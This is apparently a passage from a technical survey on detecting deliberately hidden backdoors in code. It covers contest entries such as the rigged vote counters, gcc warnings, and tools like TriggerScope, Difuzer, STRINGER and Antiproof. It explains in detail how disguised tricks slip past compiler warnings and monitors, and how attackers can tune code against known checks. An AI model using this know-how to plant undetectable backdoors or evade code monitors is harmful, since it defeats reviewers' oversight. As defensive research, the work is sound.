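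The compiler may be able to catch Maddock's entry without a run after all. The entry uses the constant position 4 in an array whose positions run from 0 to 3. `-Wall` includes a warning for positions outside an array, but according to GCC's documentation it works only with the optimisation setting `-O2`, and Wheeler's list of options has no optimisation setting. If the same test with `-O2` produced the warning, the compiler would catch 16 entries, leaving only Eastman's for AddressSanitizer.

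Unlike reading a program's code, running it reveals a bug only if that run triggers the bug. Paul Parkanzky's entry writes the day of the month as a word into a buffer too small for "second", which is one letter longer than "first" or "third". The overflow happens on election day, 2 November. AddressSanitizer would have reported nothing on 1 November, while gcc warns about the undersized buffer whatever the date.

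### Which entries the compiler caught

The contest judges scored entries by how correct they looked. gcc gave a relevant warning for each of the three highest-scoring entries, by Michal Zalewski (7.3 out of 10), Parkanzky (7.0) and Jasvir Nagra (7.0). Zalewski's program diverts a tenth of the votes through a macro that declares its own variable `t`. This hides another `t` outside the macro, so the vote goes to the first candidate in the list. The trick is hard to spot by eye, but gcc's `-Wshadow` option reports any variable that hides another of the same name.

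Wheeler also recorded whether each entry would look suspicious to an experienced developer. gcc caught 12 of the 25 that would not, but only three of the 15 that would. These numbers are small, but one plausible reason for the pattern is that tricks that could pass for honest mistakes usually copy common ones, and compiler developers write warnings for common mistakes. Strange code, such as Corey Edwards's long series of pointless macros, may not contain any recognised mistake.

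At least nine of the 15 detections came from `-Wall` or `-Wextra`. Five more needed options that programmers must request separately: two needed `-Wshadow`, two needed warnings about number conversions, and one needed strict checking against the C standard. Wheeler does not name the warning for the remaining entry, Adam Barth's. The distinction affects false alarms. GCC's developers say they leave a warning out of `-Wall` if most users would not find the code it flags questionable, or if that code is hard to avoid.

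One detection was nearly accidental. Philip Willoughby's entry adds a variable `l` to Bush's total instead of the number 1. Adding 1 doesn't trigger the conversion warning, but adding a signed variable to an unsigned total does, because the variable might be negative. Declaring `l` as unsigned would probably have avoided the warning.

### Three entries that escaped

Ten entries passed all five countermeasures. Wheeler thought that gcc should have caught one of them, by Kristian Nielsen, and that a reviewer would be suspicious of six others. The remaining three were neither caught nor suspicious.

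**Jared Sohn's entry** has a condition that seems to accept a vote for Nader in either lower or upper case:

```c
((Vote == 'n') || (Vote == 'n'))
```

Both halves test for a lowercase n. Real votes for Nader use a capital N, so they are all counted under Other. Wheeler suggested that compilers should warn when code checks the same condition twice, which gcc already did. Polacek (2014) had proposed such a warning in *Warn for P && P and P || P*, and added it to `-Wlogical-op` in April 2015 for version 6. GCC's *Wlogical op 3*, one of the compiler's own tests, contains several conditions that join equal expressions with `||`, each marked as requiring a warning.

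Wheeler used a later version with that option on, so the miss is puzzling. *Warn about redundant conditions* (Gallager, 2021) discusses an example in which gcc warns about `b == c && b == c` but not about the same repetition after `a &&`. That gap does not obviously explain the miss, because Sohn's two comparisons have their own brackets. Compiling the entry again would show whether the warning failed or Wheeler overlooked it.

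**Robert Seace's entry** unpacks the arguments of a function that counts one vote:

```c
uchar vote = arg1, *totals = arg2
```

The line appears to copy the vote and the address of the totals into variables with clearer names. But the totals are an array of `unsigned long`, each at least four bytes, and the code accesses them through the new variable as an array of single bytes. Each candidate's position is then only one byte after the previous one, so votes for the second candidate would change part of the first candidate's total.

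C allows the mistake because `arg2` is a `void *`, an address with no type attached, which a program may assign to any other kind of pointer. GCC's `-Wc++-compat` option reports such assignments because C++ forbids them, but Wheeler did not turn it on. It should flag this line, but it would also flag the usual way of requesting memory in C, where the standard function returns a `void *`. A monitor that used the option would therefore report a large share of honest C programs. The compiler did warn about the first half of the line, where `arg1` is converted to a smaller type. Wheeler did not count this warning, although a reviewer sent to the line might well have noticed the second half.

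Matthew Russotto's entry uses a table, `Tallymap`, to look up which total each character belongs to. A loop appears to fill the whole table with the position for Other before the next lines set the entries for the three candidates. But the loop's limit is `sizeof(Tally)`, the size of the much smaller array of totals, instead of `sizeof(Tallymap)`. So most of the table keeps the unusual value an earlier line gave it, and votes for Other can go to a candidate.

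No warning in the current gcc manual describes this mistake. The closest ones cover misuses of `sizeof`, such as dividing an array's size by the size of the wrong type or passing the size of a pointer instead of the size of an array. Wheeler proposed a warning for any loop that covers only part of an array, but many legitimate programs contain such loops. The other proposal, to have a person check every starting value except 0 and 1, would draw attention to the right line but require a lot of reading. The attack is also fragile, and it failed when Wheeler tried it on Cygwin, a system for running Unix programs on Windows.

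None of the three lines is unusual on its own. Sohn's is the easiest to catch because the two identical halves are next to each other in the syntax tree. To catch Russotto's, a tool needs to connect the loop's limit with the size of an array declared elsewhere, then infer that the author meant to fill the whole array.

### Layout and reformatting

Nielsen's trick relies on misleading indentation. A `while` loop reads characters until it finds one that isn't blank. An `if` statement that deals with votes for Kerry starts below it in the same column, so the loop appears to finish before the `if` begins. But no braces or semicolon end the loop, so the `if` is inside it and runs only after the program reads a blank.

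gcc has a warning for misleading indentation. Malcolm (2016), who wrote it, introduced it in *gcc 6 wmisleading indentation vs goto fail*, citing a famous flaw in Apple's software. Wheeler expected it to catch Nielsen's entry, reported the failure as a bug, and gave 31 of 40 as the result that the countermeasures should have achieved.

The lack of a warning looks deliberate, however. The warning is for code that seems to be inside a loop or condition but isn't, whereas Nielsen's code is inside one but seems not to be. A patch in GCC's *PR c/68187* also stops the compiler from warning if the body of a loop starts no further to the right than the loop itself, because GCC's developers had found honest code laid out like that and considered it untidy but not misleading. In GCC's *Please, take '-Wmisleading-indentation' out of -Wall*, a user complained about another false alarm, on a harmless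 loop in the text editor GNU ed, and a developer agreed that the warning was wrong. GCC also continued to miss some misleading code. Pinski (2021), in *No warning for misleading indentation*, confirmed another missed case and noted that clang, the other widely used free C compiler, gave no warning either. For these reasons, 30 is a safer figure than 31.

Wheeler recommends two measures elsewhere in the study that would deal with Nielsen's entry more reliably. One is a rule that every loop and condition must have braces, which is easy to check in the syntax tree. The other is a reformatter that re-indents the code according to its structure, which would visibly move the `if` to the right. Reformatting is already normal in Go, where a survey that Wheeler cites found 70% of code in the standard tool's format.

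A reformatter shows a human reviewer a layout that matches the code's actual structure, but it does not flag anything itself. It may also contain bugs that an attacker could exploit, since its developers did not expect hostile input. Wheeler proposes compiling the program before and after reformatting and comparing the results.

Syntax colouring is less dependable. Wheeler opened a Python program that uses `//`, which starts a comment in many languages but divides numbers in Python. The editor coloured the text after it as code, but Wheeler did not notice. Some editors look back only a fixed number of lines to decide whether text is in a comment, so a program's author could also make the colours wrong.

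### How far the result carries

Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the entries, which greatly raises the total they catch. Four of them match four of the five kinds of trick, and gcc was already known to warn about the fifth, `=` for `==`. As expected, together they catch all 25 entries that use those tricks. They catch five of the 15 entries with other tricks, all through gcc. One in three is probably a better guide than the overall three in four to how the same countermeasures would do against tricks Wheeler had not seen, although 15 programs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

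Wheeler anticipated the objection and replied that the aim was only to show that a small set of simple, general countermeasures can often detect underhanded code. The 15 gcc detections are enough to support that claim, since those warnings existed for other purposes and Wheeler observed them in practice. The total of 30 requires more trust, because no tool applied the naming rule and the comment and macro rules were also a matter of judgement.

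The same caution applies to the six entries that Wheeler expected a reviewer to stop. Some are blatant, such as Jamie Strachan's, which begins with an obviously scrambled shell script. Others rely on details that people can easily miss, such as Drew Vogel's `&` in place of `&&`, just as McVoy missed the assignment in the kernel. Wheeler knew that every program was malicious and had explanations of most of the tricks, and he described the ratings as a judgement call.

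One of the six, Wheeler's own, is the plainest backdoor in the collection. It checks whether it is election day and, if so, runs a second copy of the counting code that adds votes to the wrong totals. Wheeler found only the amount of duplication suspicious, and concluded that static tools would struggle with the program because it contains no misuse of the language for them to flag.

The study has no false-alarm rate because Wheeler did not try the countermeasures on a set of honest programs. The contest supplied at least one such program, a correct vote counter called `vote.c` that entrants could build on. Geir Thomassen's entry, which contains no attack, is another, but gcc warns about its number formatting, so a monitor that rejected every program with a warning would have rejected it. Wheeler knew where each attack was and could ignore irrelevant warnings, but a monitor checking a new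 program has only the list of warnings.

More precise warnings have the same problem on a smaller scale. When Polacek's check for repeated conditions was new, a tester reported in GCC's *Improve -Wlogical-op (PR c/63357)* that the check had helped find an issue or two in Wine, a program for running Windows software on other systems. It had also flagged a correct function that checks a number against the lengths of two different tables. Both tables happened to have seven entries, so gcc treated the two comparisons as the same. Even a correct warning doesn't show whether the mistake was deliberate. In Polacek's thread, David Binderman pointed out a line in a Linux driver that lists one setting twice, much like Sohn's repeated n, and nobody suggested that it was an attack.

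False alarms may matter less for a strict coding rule than for a detector. Wheeler cites a study by Les Hatton, who applied the 2004 edition of MISRA C, a set of rules for critical software, to real code and found far too many false reports for each real fault. Defenders of MISRA C answer that the rules are meant to prevent errors, and that a programmer may break one after showing that doing so is necessary and safe. Someone accepting code from an untrusted author could likewise publish the rules beforehand and send back anything that breaks them. Honest authors would have to rewrite some code, but few of their programs would then be flagged. Publishing the rules would also let attackers read them.

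The Obfuscated V entrants could not test their programs against the compiler Wheeler used, which was released many years later. Horn's rules required the programs to compile with versions of gcc between 2.95 and 3.4. Malcolm's indentation warning, for example, did not exist until 2016. An attacker today can compile a program with every warning on and rewrite it until the compiler gives none. The published entries from the 2007 Underhanded C Contest had all got past compiler warnings, so Wheeler's result for the 2004 Obfuscated V entries should not carry over to them. To counter attackers who adapt, Wheeler proposes publishing some countermeasures and keeping the details of others secret, so that nobody can test disguised code against the full set.

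### Changes to the Solidity compiler

Solidity's developers control the language, so they could do more than add a separate checker. Before the 2017 contest, they had added a warning about variables that share a built-in name, similar to gcc's optional `-Wshadow`. The warning was still incomplete after the contest, and they were extending it. According to Wheeler, they also concluded that an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, could detect some of the other attacks automatically.

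Solidity's developers had more difficulty with a second common trick. A Solidity program that holds money can include a function that runs when a payment arrives, and many programs use it to keep their own record of the balance. An attacker can make that record differ from the real amount by sending money in a way that doesn't run the function. Christian Reitwiessner, one of the developers, said this was hard to fix by changing the language. The code that keeps the record may be correct, and the fault is in assuming that every payment will run it.

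Later contests give some idea of how well the changes worked. Solidity (2020) described an entry by Luiz Soares and Boris Breslav that relied on a compiler bug, which version 0.7.3 had fixed. The organisers liked the idea but thought the code would make a reviewer suspicious. According to ChainSecurity, a firm that audits such programs, the 2022 winner still hid an attack in a harmless-looking trading program by using undefined behaviour, which is code whose effect the language does not specify. Waymouth's 2004 entry did something similar in C++, and gcc has a warning for that case.

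The 2024 contest received very few entries. In the judges' comments published by Solidity (2024), Gonçalo Sá took this as a sign that the compiler had matured, while Hadrien Croubois found the entries poor and the contest disappointing. The low turnout is weak evidence for Sá's view, since programmers may skip a contest for many reasons besides the difficulty of fooling the compiler.

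## Looking for hidden triggers in control flow

One of the vote counters Wheeler wrote triggers no compiler warnings, but it contains a condition that is true only on election day. Many backdoors likewise put something important behind a branch that the program almost never takes. A tool can search a control-flow graph for such branches without knowing how the author disguised them.

Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, in *TriggerScope*, built a tool of this kind for Android apps. Their example is a navigation app for soldiers. After 22 December 2016, it asks its server for a long route when it should ask for the shortest. In outline:

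```java
if (now.after(target)) {
    g();    // ask the server for a long route
} else {
    h();    // ask the server for the shortest route
}
```

A navigation app has good reasons to read the phone's location and send it to a server, so a scan for unexpected permissions or data flows finds nothing. If the app calls `g()` only from a certain date, tests run before then never reach it. Fratantonio and colleagues therefore examine the check closely and give less weight to the behaviour it triggers.

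### From a condition to what it guards

The search starts by listing every condition in the app, and a single app can have thousands. In compiled code, the date check above becomes a function call followed by an instruction that tests whether a number is zero. TriggerScope recovers the check's meaning by symbolic execution, which analyzes the code using labels such as "current time" in place of actual values.

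The tool then finds which code each condition controls. *Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines a condition's true branch as the statements that the program can reach only through the condition and that run if and only if it is true. It defines the false branch in the same way. Code that runs after the two branches rejoin belongs to neither.

TriggerScope simplifies Boolean formulas to work out which lines a check controls. Suppose a program calls `g()` if a date check *p* passes and `h()` if it fails, and let *q* be the condition for reaching the check. Then `g()` runs if *p* ∧ *q*, and `h()` runs if ¬*p* ∧ *q*. The line after both branches runs if (*p* ∧ *q*) ∨ (¬*p* ∧ *q*), which simplifies to *q*, so the date does not control that line. Without the simplification, the tool would treat everything after the check as depending on the date.

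TriggerScope then checks how narrow each condition is and whether the code it guards is sensitive. For sensitivity, it uses a list of Android functions that need a permission, plus file operations. If the guarded code changes a variable that a later condition tests, TriggerScope also checks the code behind that later condition.

### Measuring how narrow a condition is

The obvious measure is the share of inputs that satisfy the condition. In a small function, these are easy to count:

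```c
int february_days(int year)
{
    if (year % 400 == 0) return 29;   /*   1 year in 400 */
    if (year % 100 == 0) return 28;   /*   3 years in 400 */
    if (year % 4 == 0)   return 29;   /*  96 years in 400 */
    return 28;                        /* 300 years in 400 */
}
```

The pattern repeats every 400 years. Each cycle contains four multiples of 100, but the function has already returned for the one that is also a multiple of 400, so three reach the second `return`. If every year is equally likely, the program takes the first branch with probability 1/400, or 0.25%.

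Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions is quicker but can give the wrong answer. A year is a multiple of 4 with probability 1/4 and a multiple of 100 with probability 1/100. The probability of both is 1/100, not the product 1/400, because every multiple of 100 is also a multiple of 4. The count also depends on which inputs the program receives. Of the 199 years from 1901 to 2099, one takes the first branch and none takes the second.

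Counting the inputs that satisfy a condition also works for passwords, but it may not distinguish a backdoor from an honest check. The `sudo` backdoor in the ROSARUM benchmark accepts `let_me_in` as a password. There are 95⁹, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁷, possible passwords of that length using the 95 printable characters, and only one triggers the backdoor. If a real user's password also has nine characters, only one of the same 6.3 × 10¹⁷ satisfies the honest check, so the two conditions are equally narrow.

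Counting is misleading for the navigation app. Every date after 22 December 2016 satisfies the check, so the check looks narrow only to someone testing the app before then.

TriggerScope classifies a condition by the kind of comparison it makes, not by the number of inputs. It treats the condition as suspicious if it compares the current time with a fixed date, the phone's location with fixed bounds, or a text message with fixed text. It does not flag a game that does something every few seconds, or a comparison of a time with 0 or −1, which programmers use to check whether the time has been set.

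### How many honest apps TriggerScope flags

Fratantonio and colleagues tested TriggerScope on 9,313 benign apps and 14 malicious ones, 11 of which a contractor had written to resemble state-sponsored malware. It flagged all 14. Each step removed many of the false alarms:

| Steps applied | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|
| Find conditions on time, location or text messages | 1,386 (14.88%) |
| Keep only suspicious comparisons | 462 (4.96%) |
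| Keep only those that guard a sensitive operation | 117 (1.26%) |
| Discard comparisons with 0, −1 and similar | 35 (0.38%) |

Two of the 35 had backdoors. One, RemoteLock, lets owners lock and unlock their phones by text message, but a long fixed string in the code also unlocks any user's phone. Most of the others were legitimate, such as an app that displays a welcome message when the phone is at Yamagata station in Japan.

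Samhi and Bartel (2021) could not reproduce the low false-alarm rate in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. TriggerScope is not public, so they reimplemented it from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. The tool finished analysing 405,810 and flagged 99,651 of them, about a quarter. They estimated a false-alarm rate of 17% to 25%, depending on how many antivirus engines must call an app malicious for it to count as malicious. Time checks made up 98% of what the tool flagged.

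Samhi and Bartel then varied the settings on a smaller set of benign apps to see what would bring the rate down to about 0.3%. One way was to ignore all code outside the app's own package, which is more than 93% of the code in some apps. Another was to randomly delete over 11,500 of the 12,755 functions on the list of sensitive operations. With the shortened list, the tool failed to flag between 70% and 95% of a set of malicious apps, compared with 45.7% with the full list. These figures overstate the misses because many malicious apps have no hidden trigger.

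The list causes many of the false alarms. The function most often found behind a flagged check was `setText`, which puts text on the screen. Details missing from the original description may explain some of the gap between the two tools, although TriggerScope's developers read the replication and saw no significant problem with it.

### Difuzer's comparison with ordinary conditions

Difuzer replaces TriggerScope's fixed rules with a statistical comparison. It first finds conditions that depend on information about the phone or the outside world, such as the phone's model or a web server's reply. It inserts a dummy function call before each `if` and uses taint tracking, which follows data through a program, to see what reaches the call. Samhi and colleagues compiled a list of 1,285 functions that supply such information.

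Difuzer then calculates nine features of each condition it finds. Several record how many sensitive functions the guarded code calls, how many of those the app calls nowhere else, whether the guarded code starts background tasks, and whether it uses techniques that hide code from analysis, such as loading more code while the app runs. Another records whether the guarded code uses the values that the condition tests, on the theory that it usually does when the check is legitimate.

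One feature measures how different the two branches are. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sensitive functions that they call, the difference is

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The score is 0 if both branches call the same functions and 1 if they have none in common. The navigation app would score 0 if `g()` and `h()` contact the server through the same functions, because they differ only in what they request.

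Finally, a one-class support vector machine learns the normal range of the nine features from 10,000 conditions in benign apps and flags any condition that falls outside it. None of the features measures how often a condition is true.

Samhi and colleagues ran Difuzer on 10,000 malicious apps from 2020. It found suspicious guarded operations in 339 of them, or 259 when library code was excluded. They checked 102 of the 259 by hand, agreed that the operation was suspicious in all but one, and confirmed logic bombs in 30. One was in a phone-cleaning app that steals data if the phone's identification number doesn't match a list of known emulators, which are simulated phones for testing software. That condition is true on almost every real phone, so it would look common in a count across the app's users.

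Difuzer also flagged 354 benign apps, or 3.54%, slightly more than among the malicious ones. A flag is therefore almost useless for telling whether an app is malicious, and Samhi and colleagues do not offer Difuzer as a malware detector. It helps by showing analysts where to look. In the malicious apps, it cut the average number of conditions to read per app from 14.6 to 0.24, not counting libraries.

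### Difuzer against TriggerScope

Samhi and colleagues compared Difuzer with a re-implementation of TriggerScope on two samples of apps. The first was the 102 apps they had already checked, which favoured Difuzer because it had flagged them all. TriggerScope found two of the 30 logic bombs in this sample and none that Difuzer had missed. The second sample was 102 apps that TriggerScope had flagged. Its flags were correct for five of them, while Difuzer found logic bombs in seven, including two of the same five. Difuzer did better even on the sample that favoured TriggerScope, but neither sample could reveal logic bombs that both tools missed.

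The TriggerZoo collection can, because its makers planted the triggers and know where they are. Samhi and colleagues ran both tools on it:

| | Difuzer | TriggerScope replication |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with a malicious trigger flagged | 134 of 230 (58.3%) | 32 of 215 (14.9%) |
| Apps with a harmless trigger flagged | 41 of 156 (26.3%) | 15 of 148 (10.1%) |

TriggerScope looks only for triggers involving time, location or text messages, and seven of the ten kinds of planted trigger involve none of these, so it had little chance of a high score. Difuzer found well over half of the malicious triggers but also flagged a quarter of the apps with harmless ones. Difuzer may lack information that a human would use. Under Samhi and colleagues' definition, reading the phone's location is suspicious in a calculator but normal in a navigation app, yet none of Difuzer's nine features records what the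 app is for. Alecci, Bissyandé and colleagues later added the app's context to the method in *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection*.

### STRINGER and fixed strings

A backdoor password such as `let_me_in` is as rare an input as a real user's password, but it is written into the program. *Stringer* (Thomas, Chothia and Garcia, 2017) uses this difference to search the software of routers, cameras and other devices for backdoors. The tool finds the fixed strings that a program compares with other data and ranks them by how much code each one guards.

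A string's score is a sum over blocks of code. A block of *n* instructions adds *n* × ln(1 + *f*/*d*), where *f* is the share of routes to the block that require matching the string, and *d* is the number of edges leading into the block. If a block of 20 instructions has one incoming edge and the program can reach it only by matching the string, it adds 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9.

A backdoor that leads to the same code as an honest login gets a lower score. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, give this example:

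```c
if (strcmp(password, "_BACKDOOR_") == 0
    || is_valid_password(password)) {
    // Authenticated
}
```

Two edges lead into the authenticated block, and only one route requires the string, so *f* is 1/2 and *d* is 2. The same 20 instructions now contribute 20 × ln 1.25, or about 4.5.

STRINGER ranked the login function of a Q-See video recorder third among 15,669 functions. The strings in that function included `admin` and six secret passwords. Thomas and colleagues found it by searching the tool's reports for common usernames. They processed about 2.45 million programs at an average of 1.3 seconds each, but gave no false-alarm rate because too few suitable backdoors were publicly known to calculate one.

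ROSARUM later provided 17 backdoors, and Kokkonis and colleagues ran STRINGER on all of them. STRINGER found four, in PHP's web server, ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile. It left 5,236 strings for a person to inspect, an average of 308 per program, and 4,332 of them came from the 13 programs whose backdoors it missed.

Kokkonis and colleagues attribute STRINGER's failures to its assumption that a trigger will involve a fixed string with particular properties. STRINGER looks for readable text that the program passes to a comparison function. The trigger in Poppler, a PDF renderer, is a single character in a comment, and the one in vsFTPd is the pair `:)`. A program can test for these one character at a time, which leaves no string for STRINGER to rank. STRINGER listed no strings at all for two of the router programs.

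The miss on `sudo` is more surprising, because that backdoor passes `let_me_in` to `strcmp`, the standard C function for comparing text. Kokkonis and colleagues do not explain this miss separately. The string may have received a very low score because the code it guards only sets a variable to "success", even though that gives an attacker full control of the machine.

### Firmalice and inputs an attacker can work out

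*Firmalice* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2015) looks for login backdoors by starting from the operation that a login is meant to protect. An analyst marks an operation that only an authenticated user should be able to perform. Firmalice discards code that does not affect whether the program reaches that operation, then uses symbolic execution to work out which inputs lead to it. It reports a flaw if an attacker could determine those inputs. For example, anyone with a copy of the program can work out a hard-coded string such as `let_me_in`, but not a real user's password.

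*Firmalice* evaluates three commercial devices. According to Thomas and colleagues, the analyses took between 12 and 705 minutes, which is too slow for a large collection. Firmalice also depends on the analyst marking the right operation. Some of the secret Q-See passwords open a different control panel than usual, and Thomas and Francillon point out that finding that panel by hand would take as much work as finding the backdoor.

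### Rare special cases in honest programs

False alarms would be a problem even with a perfect measure of narrowness. The first branch of the February function runs for one year in 400, while the program that won the 2007 Underhanded C Contest leaks its key about once in 256 runs. A monitor that flagged every event as rare as that leak would also flag the February function, which is correct. Solutions to programming problems contain many such rarely used branches, because careful programmers handle an empty list, a zero or the largest permitted number separately.

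Real applications contain expiry dates, countdowns and scheduled messages, and Fratantonio and colleagues found all three among the benign apps that TriggerScope flagged. STRINGER similarly gave legitimate commands such as `HELP` the highest scores of any strings in the main function when Thomas and colleagues analysed the ordinary version of vsFTPd.

### Payloads that only give a wrong answer

If someone rewrote Wheeler's vote counter as an Android app, TriggerScope would probably flag its date check as suspicious, because it compares today's date with a fixed one. But TriggerScope would discard the check at the next step, because the code it guards only adds numbers to an array, needs no permission and accesses no files. The same applies to a rare-input backdoor in the solution to a programming problem, where the payload may only `return` the wrong number.

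A tester could drop the requirement for a sensitive operation. In Fratantonio and colleagues' results, that requirement reduced the number of benign apps flagged from 462 to 117, so dropping it would bring back most of those false alarms. A general monitor would raise even more, because it would have to consider every condition, not only those on time, location and messages. Treating the program's answer as sensitive does not help much either, because most branches in a short program affect the answer, as all four `return` lines in the February function do.

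The 2003 kernel backdoor is a partial exception, because its payload writes to a user ID, which an analyst could put on the list. Even then, a tool that kept the whole condition in one node would mark only the harmless `retval = -EINVAL` as guarded.

### Entries with no unusual branch

Some triggers do not appear in the control-flow graph. Thomas and Francillon divide backdoors into those whose code contains an explicit path from trigger to payload and those that rely on a bug to create the path. They describe a backdoor that Andriesse and Bos built into the web server Nginx. A malformed request leaves chosen values in memory, and a later function reads them by mistake. The visible condition, `have_err == 1 && err_handler`, looks like ordinary error handling.

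Several published contest entries also have nothing for a trigger detector to find:

- John Meacham's 2008 winner leaks on every image, so it has no rare case.
- Alex Olson's 2013 winner compares an account name with fixed text, as an honest program might. The damage comes from the mismatched types.
- Kester Maddock's and Robert Seace's vote counters write to the wrong memory, and neither trick needs a condition.
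- The 2015 entries that rely on NaN make the same comparison with a threshold as an honest program would.

Emmanuel Colbus's 2007 winner is a borderline case. It has a branch that prints the encryption key, but the branch depends on a debugging switch, which is common in benign programs. The control-flow graph doesn't show that the faulty call to `time` can turn the switch on.

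## Following data through the program

A program can misbehave without taking any unusual branch. In that case, where its values come from may reveal more than the order in which its statements run. The dependence graph records where values come from, and a tool can follow it backwards from an output to everything that could have affected the result, or forwards from an input to wherever the data goes.

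### Slicing backwards from an output

A backward slice is the set of statements that can affect a chosen value at a chosen point in a program. Mark Weiser introduced the idea around 1980, and Wienczkowski lists his work among the foundations of program analysis. To compute a slice, a tool starts at the chosen point and adds every statement that could have supplied the value, along with every condition that controls whether those statements run. It repeats this for everything it adds until it finds nothing new.

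Michael Dunphy's entry in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest shows what a slice can reveal. The program compares a radiation scan of a warhead with a reference scan, and a flag called `err` is supposed to reject any scan that would lead to NaN. XcottCraver prints the code, which in outline is:

```c
double dot(double *x, double *y, int n, unsigned int err) {
    ...
    if ( /* the total is zero or invalid */ ) err = 1;
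    return dp;
}

int match(...) {
    unsigned int err = 0;
    ...                        /* three calls to dot(..., err) */
    if (err > 0) return 0;     /* reject invalid data */
    ...
}
```

The slice from `err > 0` omits `err = 1`, although a reader would expect to find it there. C passes `dot` a copy of the flag, and the assignment changes only the copy. The only assignment in the slice is `err = 0`, so a tool can detect that the check never rejects anything. gcc should also warn about the parameter in `dot`, because `-Wall` and `-Wextra` together turn on a warning for parameters that a function sets but never uses.

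Slices can also show that an output depends on something it shouldn't. A vote counter's totals should depend only on the votes. Wheeler's own entry in the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest miscounts only on election day, and a slice backwards from its totals would lead to the code that reads the date. A tester who had written down that the date must not affect the totals could reject the program for that dependence alone, without deciding whether the date check is suspiciously narrow or guards a sensitive operation.

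This doesn't work if the trigger is in data that the output is supposed to depend on. A rare-input backdoor in the solution to a programming problem usually needs only the problem's own input. Some honest programs also read the state of the machine for good reasons. Two entries from 2015, by Sarah Newman and S. Gilles, divide the comparison among several processors and misbehave if the number available changes partway through. An honest program that divided its work would look up the number of processors too.

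A slice can also miss statements that change a value through a memory error. Ghislain Lemaur's 2015 entry squares differences using an exponent of 2.0, stored next to the text of a log message. A message of a certain length overruns its buffer by two bytes and makes the exponent slightly larger than 2. Raising a negative difference to that power gives NaN. The message includes the ID of the log file's owner, so an attacker can trigger the bug by giving the file an owner with a five-digit ID. A slice from the exponent leads only to the line that sets it to 2.0, unless the slicing tool has worked out that the message can overflow. For the same reason, a slice could miss that Paul Parkanzky's vote counter, which overflows a buffer on election day, depends on the date.

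### From source to sink

Taint tracking follows data forwards through a program. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, describe it as a search for a route from an untrusted source, such as a field in a web request, to a sensitive sink, such as a function that opens a file or runs a command. The tool reports the route unless it passes through an effective sanitizer, which is code that checks or cleans the data. The tool follows data through assignments, function arguments and return values, and it treats a value as tainted if the program derived it from tainted data, for instance by adding text to a tainted string.

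Most programs also call library functions whose code the tool does not read, because the code is unavailable or would take too long to analyse. The tool relies instead on summaries, which are hand-written statements of which inputs to a function affect which outputs. The summary for a function that joins two strings, for example, would mark the result as tainted if either string is. If a function has no summary, the tool treats it as passing no taint, so it can miss a real flow. Treating every such function as passing taint would produce many false alarms.

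Slicing also needs summaries. Sean Egan's 2015 entry fills its arrays with bytes that represent NaN when read as a floating-point number. It then reads the scan from text with the standard function `sscanf`, which leaves an array element unchanged if the text is not a number. With a summary in which `sscanf` always writes a value, the tool will wrongly conclude that the initial contents never reach the comparison. Changing the summary to "may write a value" keeps the connection, but it also keeps a similar one in every honest program that fills an array before reading into it.

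Taint tracking suits backdoors that leak secrets or pass an attacker's text to a command, if the list of sinks is complete enough. Many entrants in the JavaScript Misdirection Contest had to send out a secret key, and Wheeler quotes the organiser as saying that they very commonly put it in the address of an image. When the browser requests the image, the server can read the key from the address. A tool that lists only the obvious network functions as sinks would miss this.

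Other backdoors contain no data flow for a tool to detect. In the `sudo` backdoor from the ROSARUM benchmark, the password `let_me_in` determines whether a variable is set to "success", but no part of the password goes into the variable. A tool could also follow control dependences, but nearly every login check would then appear to pass tainted data to a privileged operation. Tracking the input to the output doesn't help with a backdoor that only gives a wrong answer, because versions of the program without the backdoor have the same flow.

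### Queries written by language models

Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, give an example of a code property graph query based on a flaw in GNU InetUtils telnetd, a server for remote logins. A remote user could set an environment variable called `USER`, and telnetd passed its value to the login program as an argument without cleaning it. A suitable value made the login program skip the password check. In words, the query is roughly:

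1. Find the functions that read data from the network.
2. Starting from them, find a call that sets an environment variable.
3. Find a call that reads the same variable, which may be in a different part of the program.
4. Report a candidate if the program can get from there to a call that starts another program.

An ordinary graph does not connect the second step to the third, because the value leaves the program's variables and comes back later. The detector adds an edge between the two calls. Shakevsky and colleagues use a similar approach for a flaw in Git, the version-control system. One function writes settings to a file and another reads them back, but the two treat an escape character differently. The detector adds a node for the file, links both functions to it, and checks whether they are consistent.

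CodeQL, the analysis tool behind GitHub's code scanning, misses the telnetd flaw unless someone writes a summary for a memory routine that telnetd uses. So does the graph tool Joern. Antiproof, the system that Shakevsky and colleagues built, needs no summary because it does not require data to pass from one end to the other. For each dangerous call *S*, it finds the set *R<sub>S</sub>* of functions from which the program can reach that call, and the set *R<sub>E</sub>* of functions that it can reach from an attacker's entry points. It reports a candidate if

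*R<sub>S</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>E</sub>* ≠ ∅

that is, if at least one function belongs to both sets. Antiproof therefore skips the dependence graph, which is usually the most expensive of the graphs to build.

Antiproof has language models write such queries from a collection of known vulnerabilities. A model drafts a detector for one class of flaw and runs it. The model then checks a sample of the matches for false alarms, which lack the structure of that class, and revises the detector until the detector finds every known example with few false alarms. This process produced 32 detectors for 45 classes of flaw.

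Shakevsky and colleagues tested Antiproof on 66 known vulnerabilities, 46 from bug-bounty programmes and 20 that attackers had exploited. With its best model, Antiproof found 64. CodeQL found six, and Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, found 17. These results may overstate Antiproof's advantage, because its developers collected over 400 vulnerability reports from the projects in the evaluation, and detectors refined on a project's past flaws may work unusually well on that project. A scan for unknown flaws in 50 widely used projects is a fairer test, and it had led to 12 entries in the CVE catalogue by the time they wrote the paper.

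Ignoring data flow greatly increases the number of matches. When Shakevsky and colleagues replaced Antiproof's search with Joern's data-flow analysis, the number of candidates fell from 32,705 to 2,028, while the number of vulnerabilities found fell from 64 to 46. With its own search, Antiproof produced about 500 candidates per vulnerability, far too many for a person to read. It passes them to other language models, which set up a copy of the target program and try to attack it. In the scan of 50 projects, the models demonstrated an attack for 510 of 17,574 candidates, or 2.9%. Some of the others may still be exploitable, since the models could have missed a working attack.

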